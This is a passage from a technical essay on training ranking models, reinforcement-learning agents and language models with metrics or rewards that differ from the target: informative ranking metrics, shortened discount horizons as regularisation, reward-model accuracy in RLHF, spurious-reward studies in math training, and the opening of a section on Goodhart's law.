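| NDCG | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Reciprocal rank | 1.00 | 0.13 |

If users read all of the first ten results and nothing else, precision at 10 is the exact metric and the two engines are equally good on this query. But engine B ranks seven irrelevant documents above its first relevant one. If another query has three more documents like those seven, engine B's relevant documents drop to ranks 11 and 12, and its precision at 10 falls to zero. Engine A would keep its two relevant documents at the top. Training on average precision would penalise engine B for this weakness, which doesn't affect its precision at 10 on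 the first query.

### Informative metrics

Developers usually train a ranker on the measure that they believe reflects user satisfaction. Yilmaz, in *Arama Motoru Gelistirme Dongusu*, slides on work with Stephen Robertson, calls this "a common misconception". Yilmaz argues that a metric summarises the training data, so the learner can use only what the summary preserves. A metric is informative if its value reveals a lot about which documents in the list are relevant.

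In the example, there are 15,504 ways to place 5 relevant documents among 20 ranks. Precision at 10 can take only six values, and 5,400 of these arrangements give a value of 0.2. If all arrangements are equally likely, precision at 10 provides about 2 of the 13.9 bits needed to identify the arrangement.

Macdonald, Santos and Ounis (2012), in *The whens and hows of learning to rank for web search*, give a smaller example with one highly relevant document, two relevant ones and one irrelevant one. Across the 24 possible orderings, precision over all four documents takes one value, reciprocal rank takes two, and average precision takes four. They count nine values for NDCG, although the formula above gives twelve.

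Yilmaz and Robertson used a maximum-entropy method to compare metrics on real rankings. From a metric's value alone, they estimated the probability that each rank holds a relevant document, assuming as little else as possible, and checked how well these probabilities reproduced the actual ranking's quality. Average precision was more informative than NDCG about which documents were relevant, even though NDCG was more closely correlated with precision at 10. A metric that closely tracks the target in evaluation may therefore not be the best one to train on.

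The description of a metric as a summary needs some qualification, because many learners see more than one number per query. LambdaRank, one of the two methods in the experiments, looks at every pair of documents in which one is more relevant than the other. It pushes their scores sᵢ and sⱼ apart with a force of

|ΔM| / (1 + e^(sᵢ − sⱼ))

where sᵢ is the score of the more relevant document and ΔM is the change in the metric if the two documents swapped places. The relevance labels set the direction of the push and the metric sets its strength. If the metric ignores a swap, the learner ignores that pair.

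Engines A and B each have 75 pairs of a relevant and an irrelevant document. Swapping the documents in a pair changes precision at 10 only if exactly one of them is in the top 10, which is true of 38 pairs. Swapping any of the 75 pairs changes average precision and NDCG.

Robertson and Zaragoza (2007), in *On rank-based effectiveness measures and optimization*, studied how such measures respond as a ranker's parameters change. Moving a relevant document above an irrelevant one either raises a sensible measure or leaves it unchanged, so a single swap never raises one sensible measure and lowers another. This limits the harm from training on the wrong measure but doesn't remove it, because a change to the ranker usually swaps many pairs at once. Suppose engine C puts the relevant documents at ranks 8, 9, 10, 19 and 20. Its precision at 10 is 0.3, better than engine A's 0.2, but its average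 precision is only 0.22 against 0.60. A learner trained on average precision would choose engine A, which is the wrong engine for users who read exactly ten results.

### LambdaRank and SoftRank

The experiments used LambdaRank and SoftRank. SoftRank treats each document's score as uncertain, with a normal distribution around the computed value. Ranks then become probabilities, and the expected value of a metric changes smoothly with the scores. The slides give these results on new queries, on a scale from 0 to 100:

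| Trained on | LambdaRank, P@10 | LambdaRank, NDCG@10 | SoftRank, P@10 | SoftRank, NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P@10 | 52.73 | 61.81 | 54.44 | 62.24 |
| NDCG@10 | 52.77 | 62.37 | 54.72 | 62.41 |
| NDCG, whole list | 53.27 | 62.90 | 54.92 | 62.98 |
| Average precision | 54.21 | 61.29 | 54.96 | 63.03 |

Training LambdaRank on average precision instead of precision at 10 raises precision at 10 by 1.48 points, or about one more relevant result in the top ten for every seven queries. With SoftRank the gain is 0.52 points, or about one more for every 19 queries. SoftRank's smoothing may explain the smaller gain, since it makes even precision at 10 respond slightly to swaps near the top-ten cutoff.

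The one clear failure was training LambdaRank on average precision, which gave an NDCG@10 of 61.29, more than a point below training on NDCG@10 itself. Average precision treats all relevant documents alike, so it doesn't reward the learner for ranking an excellent page above a fair one. Robertson, Kanoulas and Yilmaz developed a version that uses grades in *Extending Average Precision to Graded Relevance Judgments*. With SoftRank, however, training on ordinary average precision gave the best NDCG@10 of any training measure.

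When average precision was the target, training on it gave the best result with both methods. Training on a different metric helped only when the target metric discarded information.

Yilmaz and Robertson also varied the number of features and the amount of training data, using queries from a commercial search engine. They compared training on the target, either precision at 10 or NDCG@10, with training on a more informative measure, average precision or whole-list NDCG respectively:

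| Features | Part of the 2,000 training queries | All 2,000 queries | 30,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No significant difference | No significant difference | Not tested |
| 9 | Informative measure better | No significant difference | Not tested |
| 382 | Informative measure better | Informative measure better | Informative measure better |

With two features, a ranker has so little to learn that even a crude metric provides enough information. With nine features, the exact metric catches up once there are 2,000 queries, which is the crossover in sample size expected from the delivery example. With 382 features, any crossover lies beyond 30,000 queries.

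### When matching the measures is best

Donmez, Svore and Burges, also using LambdaRank, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in 2009. Macdonald and colleagues summarise the finding as being that the best measure to train on is the one used for testing, given enough training queries. The training sets had 10,000 and 30,000 queries.

Sample size explains part of the disagreement. A metric that ignores most pairs needs more queries to provide the same amount of guidance. With enough queries this handicap disappears, leaving the bias from training on the wrong measure, as in the comparison of engines A and C. Both groups could therefore be describing the same relationship at different sample sizes.

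But the number of queries alone can't explain the difference between these results, because Yilmaz and Robertson still found an advantage for the informative measures with 30,000 queries. How much data is enough also depends on the number of features, how many documents have labels for each query, and how much information the target metric ignores. A developer may only be able to find out whether there was enough data by training on both measures.

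*New Insights into Metric Optimization for Ranking-based Recommendation* (Li, Urbano and Hanjalic, 2021) cites two exceptions from the 2009 study itself. Training on NDCG over the whole list can give a significantly better NDCG@10 than training on NDCG@10, and training on other measures can give a better reciprocal rank than training on reciprocal rank. These exceptions fit the general conclusion if measures that ignore more of the list need more queries.

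### Web search with few training queries

Macdonald and colleagues examined the other extreme, training on only tens of queries. They used two learners that directly maximise a chosen measure. AFS adds features to the ranker one at a time, while AdaRank repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve results on queries it currently handles badly. One measure they trained on was expected reciprocal rank (ERR), which models a user who reads down the list and is likely to stop after a highly relevant result.

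For two sets of web queries, from 2009 and 2010, the learners had 42 and 30 training queries respectively and 75 kinds of features. These are the scores on ERR at rank 20, averaged over training cutoffs from 10 to 5,000 documents:

| Learner and test queries | Trained on ERR | NDCG | Average precision | Reciprocal rank | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFS, 2009 | 0.136 | 0.158 | 0.141 | 0.133 | 0.122 |
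| AdaRank, 2009 | 0.133 | 0.139 | 0.141 | 0.134 | 0.134 |
| AFS, 2010 | 0.132 | 0.129 | 0.132 | 0.138 | 0.083 |
| AdaRank, 2010 | 0.087 | 0.104 | 0.103 | 0.110 | 0.105 |

Training on NDCG beat training on ERR in three of the four comparisons. Macdonald and colleagues recommend NDCG as the training measure and say their results support the earlier finding. The evidence is weaker than this suggests. On the 2010 queries, the best training measure was reciprocal rank, one of the least informative. On the 2009 queries, where the informative measures did best, the choice of training measure had no statistically significant effect. Each test set had only about 50 queries, too few to detect differences of a point or less.

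Their other results fit the idea of informative metrics better. When average precision was the target, training on it was best or tied for best in five of six comparisons. For queries with a single correct page, such as a particular organisation's home page, all measures except precision gave similar results. Each measure then depends only on the position of one document, so none adds much information.

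Precision did badly because many of the cutoffs were deep. If the ranker sorts 1,000 documents and the metric is precision at 1,000, every ordering gets the same score, so the learner gets no guidance. With AFS, training on precision gave an average reciprocal rank of 0.41 on home-page queries, compared with about 0.7 for the other measures. So a training metric that differs from the target, as average precision also did, can do great harm if it discards more information than the target does.

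The choice of cutoff had little effect for the other measures, and Macdonald and colleagues suggest a cutoff of 10 because it saves time. With 5,000 documents per query, AFS took 2,097 seconds to train on NDCG@10 and 6,097 seconds on NDCG@1000. Judging by the LambdaRank and SoftRank results, training on the deeper measure seems to add about half a point, and a developer with thousands of queries might accept the extra time for that gain.

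Jiang, Adigun and colleagues (2020) remark in *Optimizing Black-box Metrics with Adaptive Surrogates* that precision at K is sometimes better when the training loss uses a different K from the evaluation. They give no figures for this, but their method uses the idea by training the model on a combination of a few smooth losses, which could be ranking losses with different cutoffs. It makes small changes to the model, measures how the losses and the target metric respond, and adjusts the combination accordingly. The method therefore uses the exact metric only to choose the few numbers that define the combination, and fits the model's many parameters to the smooth losses.

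### Recommender systems

Li and colleagues ran a similar comparison on recommender systems, which rank products or articles for each user. They trained a simple model on four datasets with 2,465 to 20,531 users. The model represents each user and each item by 32 numbers, which it uses to predict how well a user and an item match.

Training on reciprocal rank gave the worst results throughout, even when reciprocal rank was the test measure. This measure depends only on the first relevant item in a ranking, although every user had at least 20 relevant items in the training data. Li and colleagues attribute the poor results to this lost information. Such a narrow objective may also be harder to optimise.

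Another of their measures, rank-biased precision, models a user who moves from each item to the next with probability p:

RBP = (1 − p) Σ rel(r) × p^(r − 1)

With p = 0.8, the user looks at 5 items on average, and with p = 0.95, at 20. Li and colleagues used LambdaRank to train models on each version. Training for the patient user (p = 0.95) gave better results on every test measure, including the one for the impatient user (p = 0.8). The same swaps improve both versions, but an item at rank 11 has 60% of the weight of the top item when p = 0.95 and only 11% when p = 0.8. The metric for the impatient user therefore depends little on most of the list.

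For a second training method, which works on whole lists, they derived a loss from rank-biased precision that no longer depends on p. It adds up the ranks of the relevant documents and subtracts the lowest possible total, which gives 39 − 15 = 24 for engine A and 74 − 15 = 59 for engine B. Each result is the number of pairs, out of 75, in which an irrelevant document ranks above a relevant one. The loss gives every such mistake the same weight, which no user model in the study does. On average, training on it still gave significantly better results than training on average precision or NDCG on all six test measures.

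The advantage was not consistent across datasets, and a single training run could easily give the opposite result. Li and colleagues also chose the best of 3,000 epochs separately for each test measure, and they describe a training set and a test set but no validation set. If they chose epochs by test performance, all the scores are somewhat inflated, though this would not obviously favour one training measure over another.

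### Lower variance or more information?

An informative metric could help because it makes the ranker less sensitive to the sample, as a penalty does, or because it uses labels that the exact metric ignores. In ranking, the two are closely connected, because the extra information lowers the variance of the choice between rankers, just as more data would. Suppose a developer is choosing between two rankers, and the better one leads by an average of 1 point of precision at 10, with the difference having a standard deviation of 20 points across queries. With 400 queries, the average difference has a standard error of 1 point, so the developer picks the better ranker 84% of the time. If the lead in average precision is 2 points with the same standard deviation, the developer picks correctly 98% of the time. Using precision at 10, the developer would need 1,600 queries to do as well.

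A penalty lowers variance without using more of the labels. Three results suggest that this kind of regularisation accounts for little of the gain.

Yilmaz and Robertson used early stopping with both metrics. They trained each ranker for 300 epochs and kept the version from the epoch that did best on 1,000 separate validation queries, usually scored by the test measure. Training for too long therefore does not by itself explain why the rankers trained on the exact metric did worse. The exact metric was also part of the winning procedure, because they used it to choose which epoch to keep.

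Scores on the training data also suggest that training on average precision works more like choosing among near-ties with extra information than like shrinkage. A shrinkage penalty should make the exact metric noticeably worse on the training sample, but precision at 10 followed almost the same course there whether the ranker trained on it or on average precision. The researchers then made 4,600 small random changes to the weights of the ranker trained on average precision. None raised its precision at 10 on the training queries by more than 0.3 points. Tiny improvements were more common than for the ranker trained on precision at 10, so training on average precision had slightly lowered precision at 10 on the sample. On the test queries, improvements were less common than for the ranker trained on precision at 10.

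With LambdaRank, most of the gain in precision at 10 seems to come from information about documents below rank ten. NDCG@10 uses the same ten results as precision at 10 but also takes account of their order and grades. Training on it raised precision at 10 by only 0.04 points, while training on measures that cover the whole list raised it by 0.54 and 1.48 points. With SoftRank, training on NDCG@10 gave about half of the largest gain, so the share that comes from lower-ranked documents depends on the learner.

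A stricter test would be to train on precision at 10 with a well-tuned weight penalty and measure how much of the gap closes. If the information-based explanation is right, the penalty should close only a small part of the gap, and labelling more queries should close much more.

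## Shorter horizons and inexact rewards in reinforcement learning

In search ranking, the training measures that helped often used more of each result list than the target measure did. A reinforcement learning agent, however, can sometimes do better by considering less of the future than its designers care about.

An agent acts in a series of steps and collects rewards. Its makers usually score it by the discounted total, which multiplies a reward arriving t steps from now by γ^t. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 50 steps away keeps 61% of its value, and with γ = 0.9 it keeps 0.5%. The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), so these two settings correspond to horizons of roughly 100 and 10 steps.

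Let γₑ be the discount factor in the goal and γ the one that the agent uses to plan. If γ is smaller than γₑ, the agent is planning for the wrong goal. Suppose γₑ is 0.99 and the agent can have a reward of 1 now or 2 in ten steps. If it plans with 0.99, it values the later reward at 1.81 and waits. With 0.9, it values the later reward at 0.70 and takes the 1, a mistake that more data would not correct.

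### Why a shorter horizon can help

A long horizon gives a lot of weight to distant consequences, and small errors in the agent's estimates of them add up. Suppose an agent chooses once between two jobs. Job A pays a bonus of 0.5 immediately. From the next step on, each job pays a constant amount per step for ever, and the agent has only a noisy estimate of the difference. It multiplies that estimate by γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 for γ = 0.99 and 9 for γ = 0.9. If the estimate has a standard error of 0.05 with little data and 0.005 with 100 times as much, the agent's chances of choosing the job that is better under γₑ = 0.99 are:

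| True extra pay per step in job B | Data | Better job | Planning with γ = 0.99 | Planning with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Little | A | 54% | 87% |
| 0 | 100 times as much | A | 84% | 100% |
| 0.02 | Little | B | 62% | 24% |
| 0.02 | 100 times as much | B | 99.9% | 0% |

When there is little data and the jobs' later pay is really the same, the agent with the correct horizon does hardly better than chance, because the noise in its estimate is much larger than the bonus. The short horizon protects the agent from this noise. But if job B really pays more later, the short horizon usually leads to the wrong choice, and with plenty of data it always does.

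Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, proved a general bound with the same trade-off. Their agent knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and R_max, but has to estimate where each action leads from n observations of every action in every state. It then follows the policy that would be best if the estimates were correct. A policy is a rule that specifies an action for each state. With probability at least 1 − δ, the value that the agent loses compared with the best possible policy is at most

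R_max (γₑ − γ) / ((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) + (2R_max / (1 − γ)²) × √(ln(2|S||A||Π| / δ) / 2n)

where |S| is the number of states, |A| the number of actions, and |Π| the number of policies that could turn out to be best.

The first term is the bias from planning with γ instead of γₑ. A reward of 1 at every step is worth 100 under γₑ = 0.99 but 10 under γ = 0.9, so with R_max = 1 the bias term is 90. The second term covers errors in the estimates. It contains the factor 1/(1 − γ) twice, once because a longer horizon allows larger total rewards and once because errors build up over more steps. Reducing γ from 0.99 to 0.9 cuts the multiplier 2/(1 − γ)² from 20,000 to 200.

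The bound is very loose. With ten states and two actions, there are at most 1,024 policies, and none can lose more than 100. With δ = 0.05, the bound falls below 100 only after about 270,000 observations of each action in each state for γ = 0.99, and after about 2,700 for γ = 0.9. In *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) calculated which γ minimises the bound for problems of this size. It is zero below 50,000 observations, the full γₑ above 900,000, and an intermediate value only between those figures. They found that in actual problems an intermediate value is best over a much wider range.

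### Counting the policies that could be best

The number |Π| plays the same role as the number of candidates in the bound for a list of classifiers. If γ is zero, only the immediate reward matters, and the agent knows the rewards, so only one policy can be best (barring ties), wherever the actions lead. With a larger γ, the best action also depends on where each action leads, so more policies could be best, and an error in the estimates can lead the agent to choose the wrong one.

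Jiang and colleagues prove that raising γ never removes a policy from this set. They compare the original world with a slower version of it. If the state stays the same on 91% of steps in the slower version, an agent with γ = 0.99 faces the same choices there as an agent with γ = 0.9 does in the original. Any policy that is best for the short horizon in the original world is therefore best for the long horizon in the slower one. For γ close enough to 1, the set contains at least |A|^(|S| − 2) policies, or 256 of the 1,024 in the example.

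This result left open whether the number rises gradually or jumps. Arumugam and colleagues generated random worlds with ten states and counted the different policies that were best in at least one of them. The count rose gradually, with a fitted curve going from 1 at γ = 0 to about 20 at γ = 0.99. That is far below 256 because the theorem covers every possible world, while their sample contained only typical ones.

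The counting argument requires known rewards, because if the agent has to estimate them too, any policy could be best at any γ. Jiang and colleagues cover this case with a second bound, based on how closely the possible value estimates can match random noise. This measure rose with γ in their simulations, but they did not prove that it must.

### Experiments on random problems

Jiang and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,000 random problems with ten states, two actions and γₑ = 0.99. In each state, each action led to one of five randomly chosen states. The agent was given data from 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of ten random actions each, estimated the rewards and transitions from them, and planned with values of γ between 0 and 0.99. The researchers then scored its policy in the true environment using γₑ.

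The best γ for planning averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, far below 0.99. This average rose with the number of runs, and the best γ rose with more data in almost every individual problem. Arumugam and colleagues later replicated the pattern.

This is regularisation in the strict sense, by the test for telling apart the reasons a different metric helps. In a related experiment, Jiang and colleagues scored each policy with γₑ, both in the agent's estimated model and in the true environment. A longer planning horizon always improved the score in the estimated model, which corresponds to training performance. In the true environment, the score improved at first and then got worse as the horizon lengthened.

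A horizon of two or three steps does well here partly because each action leads to a random mixture of states, so the effects of one choice soon fade. It would do very badly in a task where every reward is far away. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari) studies which features of the rewards and transitions limit the bias side of the trade-off, meaning the loss from a short horizon when the agent's model is accurate.

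An agent can choose γ by cross-validation. It plans with one part of the data, estimates a model from the rest, and scores the policy on that model with γₑ. In the random problems, this came close to the best fixed γ for every amount of data. But the scores are biased because a policy's value is not a simple average over the data. In a model estimated from a few observations, a short-sighted policy can look better than it is.

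The same pattern appears when an agent has a perfect simulator but limited time to use it. Jiang and colleagues ran a program that plans each move in a game about collecting rock samples by simulating possible futures. With 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulations, an intermediate planning depth gave the highest reward, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations.

Wrong assumptions other than a shortened horizon can also work. Arumugam and colleagues had the agent plan as if it would sometimes take random actions by mistake, though it made no such mistakes when carrying out the plan. This makes it harder to tailor a plan to quirks of the estimated model. Performance was again best at an intermediate rate of imaginary mistakes, and this best rate fell as the amount of data grew.

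### A lower discount as a penalty

For one family of learning methods, a lower discount factor is exactly equivalent to a penalty. Temporal-difference learning estimates the value V(s) of each state s, meaning the expected discounted reward from there on, without building a model of the environment. When the agent moves from s to s′ and receives reward r, the method changes the parameters of V by

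α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)] ∇V(s)

where α is the learning rate and ∇V(s) is the slope of the estimate with respect to the parameters.

Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this update can be rewritten with the full discount factor γₑ. Taking a factor of γ/γₑ out of the bracket gives

α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)] = α(γ/γₑ) [(γₑ/γ)r + γₑV(s′) − V(s) − ((γₑ − γ)/γ)V(s)]

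After multiplication by ∇V(s), the last term is the slope of λV(s)², with

λ = (γₑ − γ) / 2γ

So learning with the lower discount γ produces exactly the same sequence of estimates as learning with the full discount γₑ if we also add a penalty of λ times the squared values, multiply rewards by γₑ/γ, and multiply the learning rate by γ/γₑ. For γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, λ is 0.05, rewards are 10% larger, and the learning rate is 9% smaller. The penalty resembles the m² in the delivery example, but it applies to the predicted values and comes with a change in rewards.

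Amit and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 random worlds, each a 4 × 4 grid with a high reward in one square. The agent had to estimate the value of each square under random movement, with γₑ = 0.99. When there was little data, a lower γ made the estimates significantly more accurate. An ordinary penalty on squared parameters helped about as much. Both methods also improved the results when the agent had to choose its actions. Using them together could help considerably more than using either alone.

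Results were less regular in simulated robot tasks with neural networks. The researchers limited training to 200,000 time steps and scored agents by their undiscounted total reward. Values of γ around 0.99 worked best with all 200,000 steps. Lower values generally worked better with fewer steps, but the best value and the size of the gain varied widely between tasks. The ordinary penalty helped more than a lower γ in some tasks and less in others.

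### Uneven data

Under this equivalence, each visit to a state applies the penalty once, so a state gets less regularisation the less often the agent visits it, and none if the agent never does. This is a weakness because the rarely visited states have the least reliable estimates.

Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Discount Regularization*, found the same problem in agents that plan with an estimated model. They proved that a lower discount leads to the same policy as keeping the full discount and mixing the estimated transitions with one fixed distribution over states, giving that distribution a weight of

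ε = (γₑ − γ) / γₑ

The agent therefore plans as if, with probability ε at each step, it will jump to a state that doesn't depend on its action. These jumps add the same constant to the value of every action, so they don't change which action is best. The rest of the future value is multiplied by 1 − ε, which reduces the discount factor from γₑ to (1 − ε)γₑ = γ.

For γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, ε is about 9% for every action, whether the agent has tried it ten times or 1,000 times. The mixing is equivalent to adding one imaginary observation to the data in the first case and 100 in the second. A standard Bayesian prior would add the same number in both cases. If that number were ten, the prior would have a weight of 50% for the rarely tried action and 1% for the well-tried one, so the agent would rely on the data where it has plenty. Rathnam and colleagues report that a uniform prior of this kind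 did better than a lower discount factor in all the environments they tested.

The experimental evidence on uneven data is less clear than the theory. Amit and colleagues confirmed that a lower discount helped less when the data covered the grid unevenly, but the ordinary penalty also helped less. The earlier *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Rathnam, Murphy and Doshi-Velez, 2021) could not isolate the effect of uneven data. In one of its experiments, an agent chose between a reward of 0.1 at one end of a grid and a reward of 1 at the other. A lower discount helped as a regulariser when the data came from random actions, but stopped helping as more of the data came from the best policy.

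### Choosing a reward for a limited agent

Discounting is one of many ways in which an agent's reward can differ from its designer's goal. Singh, Lewis and Barto turned the choice of reward into an optimisation problem in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). Let F be the designer's score for everything that happens during an agent's life. The optimal reward is

r* = the r that maximises E[F(life of an agent that learns from r)]

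If the designer can choose F itself as the reward, the best available reward is never worse than F, and it can be better if the agent has limits. In one simulation, an agent's score depended only on how often it was not hungry, but it could not eat while thirsty. The best reward was lower when the agent was both hungry and thirsty than when it was only hungry, although thirst had no direct effect on the score. The agent had a limited lifetime in which to learn, and with this reward it learned sooner that drinking was useful.

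Sorg, Singh and Lewis developed the argument in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010). An agent that could plan perfectly would need only a reward for achieving the designer's goal. But suppose the goal is to reach food five steps away, and the agent can look only two steps ahead. Under the designer's reward, every action looks equally good at first. A small bonus for entering places it has not visited recently would keep the agent moving until the food was within two steps.

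In principle, the right reward can fully compensate for a short horizon. An agent that considers only its next reward will behave perfectly if that reward is r + γₑV*(s′), where V*(s′) is the value of the next state under the best policy. This is rarely practical, because a designer who knew V* would already have solved the problem. The designer has to try candidate rewards and score the resulting behaviour with F, much as Jiang and colleagues scored each planning horizon with γₑ.

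Most of these gains do not come from regularisation. The bonus for visiting new places guides the agent where the exact reward does not, and it would be just as useful if the agent had a perfect model of the world. A changed reward reduces overfitting only if the agent is limited by a shortage of data.

### Accurate reward models that train badly

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, meaning how often it ranks two answers in the same order as people do. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), Yanjun Chen and colleagues used reward models of varying accuracy to train language models to write long answers to questions. Moderately accurate reward models often produced better language models than the most accurate ones did.

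Razin and colleagues offered an explanation in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025). A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order in which it ranks answers, while the speed of training also depends on how far apart their scores are. They proved that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training extremely slow if it gives similar scores to the answers the language model tends to produce. Experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the theory.

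Suppose, for example, that a language model gives three answers equally often, with true values of 1, 0.9 and 0. One reward model scores them 0.01, 0.009 and 0, which puts every pair in the right order. Another scores them 0.9, 1 and 0, which gets one pair in three wrong. The basic training method changes each answer's weight in proportion to its probability and to the difference between its reward and the average. At the start, the true value rises about 98 times as fast with the less accurate reward model. With unlimited training, however, the accurate reward model would lead to the best answer and the other only to the second best.

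A higher learning rate or dividing the rewards by their standard deviation, as some training methods do, would fix this example. Neither helps if the reward model gives identical scores to all the answers that the language model produces. Another language model with more varied answers might learn well from the same reward model, so the best reward model depends on which language model is being trained.

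By the earlier classification, this benefit comes from easier optimisation. It would remain even with unlimited questions, as long as training time was limited. Optimising too far against a reward model is a separate effect, which can make results worse.

### Random rewards

The most extreme reports of useful wrong rewards come from mathematics. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a larger version of the model in the single-problem experiments, with five different rewards. The model started at 49.4% on the MATH-500 test and gained:

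| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer that the original model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A specific wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

For the wrong-answer reward, the researchers selected problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded that answer.

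The effect was much weaker in other model families and on newer problems. Llama and OLMo models usually improved little or got worse with spurious rewards. Training on a single problem, which had worked well for Qwen models, also failed to help most models from other families. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data cutoff, correct rewards clearly helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B more than the other rewards, which changed its score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

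Random rewards cannot tell a model which answers are right, so the improvement must have another source. Researchers have proposed several.

Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement to habits the model already had. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code. It got 61% of those answers right, and a much smaller share of the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Making the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training. Code was only part of the explanation, because rewarding wrong answers still improved results on MATH-500 when answers containing Python received no reward.

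They also proposed a mechanism that would strengthen such habits. The training method, GRPO, compares several answers to the same problem and reinforces those with above-average rewards. When rewards are random, these comparisons cancel out on average. But GRPO also has a clipping rule, which stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by a set proportion, such as 20%. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches that limit at 0.012, while one with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching it. Clipping therefore holds back rare tokens more than common ones. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, the consistent improvement disappeared, and individual runs got better or worse by chance.

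Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this account. They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to provide a useful learning signal. They find that clipping makes a model's answers less varied, but that this alone doesn't make them more accurate. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. They argue that random rewards do less damage to a stronger model because it gives fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by accident.

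Contaminated tests are another possible cause. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases. Llama3.1-8B did so in 3.8%. Both rates were zero on a newer test, which suggests that the Qwen model had seen many of the MATH-500 problems in training. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in its training data. Only correct rewards steadily improved performance on these. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model's ability.

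The starting score may also have been too low. Wu and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen models scored considerably worse with the standard chat format, and that much of the apparent gain only brought the model up to the score it could reach without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also found discrepancies between the starting scores in this and similar papers and official or standardised results.

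Contamination and low starting scores don't explain everything. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, obtained gains from random rewards on newly generated problems. They took two versions of the same OLMo model, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when its developers had begun training it on more selective data. Both versions trained on exactly the same stored answers with the same random rewards, 16 times for each set of answers:

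| Source of the answers | Average gain, earlier version | Average gain, later version | Best final score, earlier version | Best final score, later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.6 points | 4.5 points | 9.5% | 80.0% |
| Later version | 2.9 points | 13.7 points | 14.0% | 57.0% |

The earlier version started at 2.5% and the later one at 13.5%. The answers and rewards were identical, so the number of wrong answers rewarded by accident cannot explain the difference between the versions. Mao and colleagues conclude that the later version had abilities it wasn't yet using. In another experiment, they replaced the question text with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%.

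The averages are a better guide than the best runs to what random rewards do on their own, because the researchers identified the best runs by their scores on problems with known answers. A developer would also need correct answers to pick out a run that reached 80%.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, describes the cause as unresolved, partly because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings. The explanations are also compatible, since a model could have memorised test problems and also have useful habits, and training could bring out either.

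None of this is good evidence that a wrong reward reduces overfitting. In the main experiment, every spurious reward did worse than the correct one. A random reward does make the result independent of the training answers, but leaving the model untrained would do the same. If the gains come from skills or memories the model already had, they could occur whether or not the correct reward led to overfitting.

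Random rewards may be more useful as a control. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing new training methods on several families of models and including spurious rewards for comparison. If a new reward improves a model no more than random rewards do, the improvement probably does not come from the information in that reward.

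## When an imperfect metric does harm

More data reduces the variance of a model but not the bias from a wrong metric, so a metric that helps with data from four deliveries can do harm with data from 100. A wrong metric can also do more harm the harder the learner optimises it, because the options with the best scores are often those whose scores are too high.

Strong optimisation can widen both the sampling gap and the metric gap, because it favours models that scored well by luck and models that the metric rates too highly. If a model's training score improves while its true risk gets worse, those two numbers alone don't show whether more data would help. Scoring the model on new cases with the training metric would separate the causes. A bad score points to the sample, while a good score with high true risk means the problem is the metric.

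### Selecting for noise and selecting for extremes

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising a measure can break its relationship with the goal. The regressional and extremal types require only that someone selects options by their scores. The causal type involves interventions that change how the measure and the goal are related, and the adversarial type involves other agents with their own aims.

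In the regressional type, an option scores highly partly because it is good and partly because its score is too high. Suppose the true quality G of a set of candidate models is normally distributed with variance 1, and each score is M = G + ξ, where ξ is independent normal noise with variance s². Then

E[G | M = m] = m / (1 + s²)

If s² is 1, a model that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. The candidate with the highest score is still the best choice, but its quality will probably be lower than its score.

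The effect of more data depends on where ξ comes from. If it comes from scoring each model on n cases with an exact metric, its variance might be 100/n. A model that scores 4 then has an expected quality of 2 with 100 cases and 3.96 with 10,000. If ξ is instead a fixed error in the metric, the expected quality stays at 2 however many cases there are.

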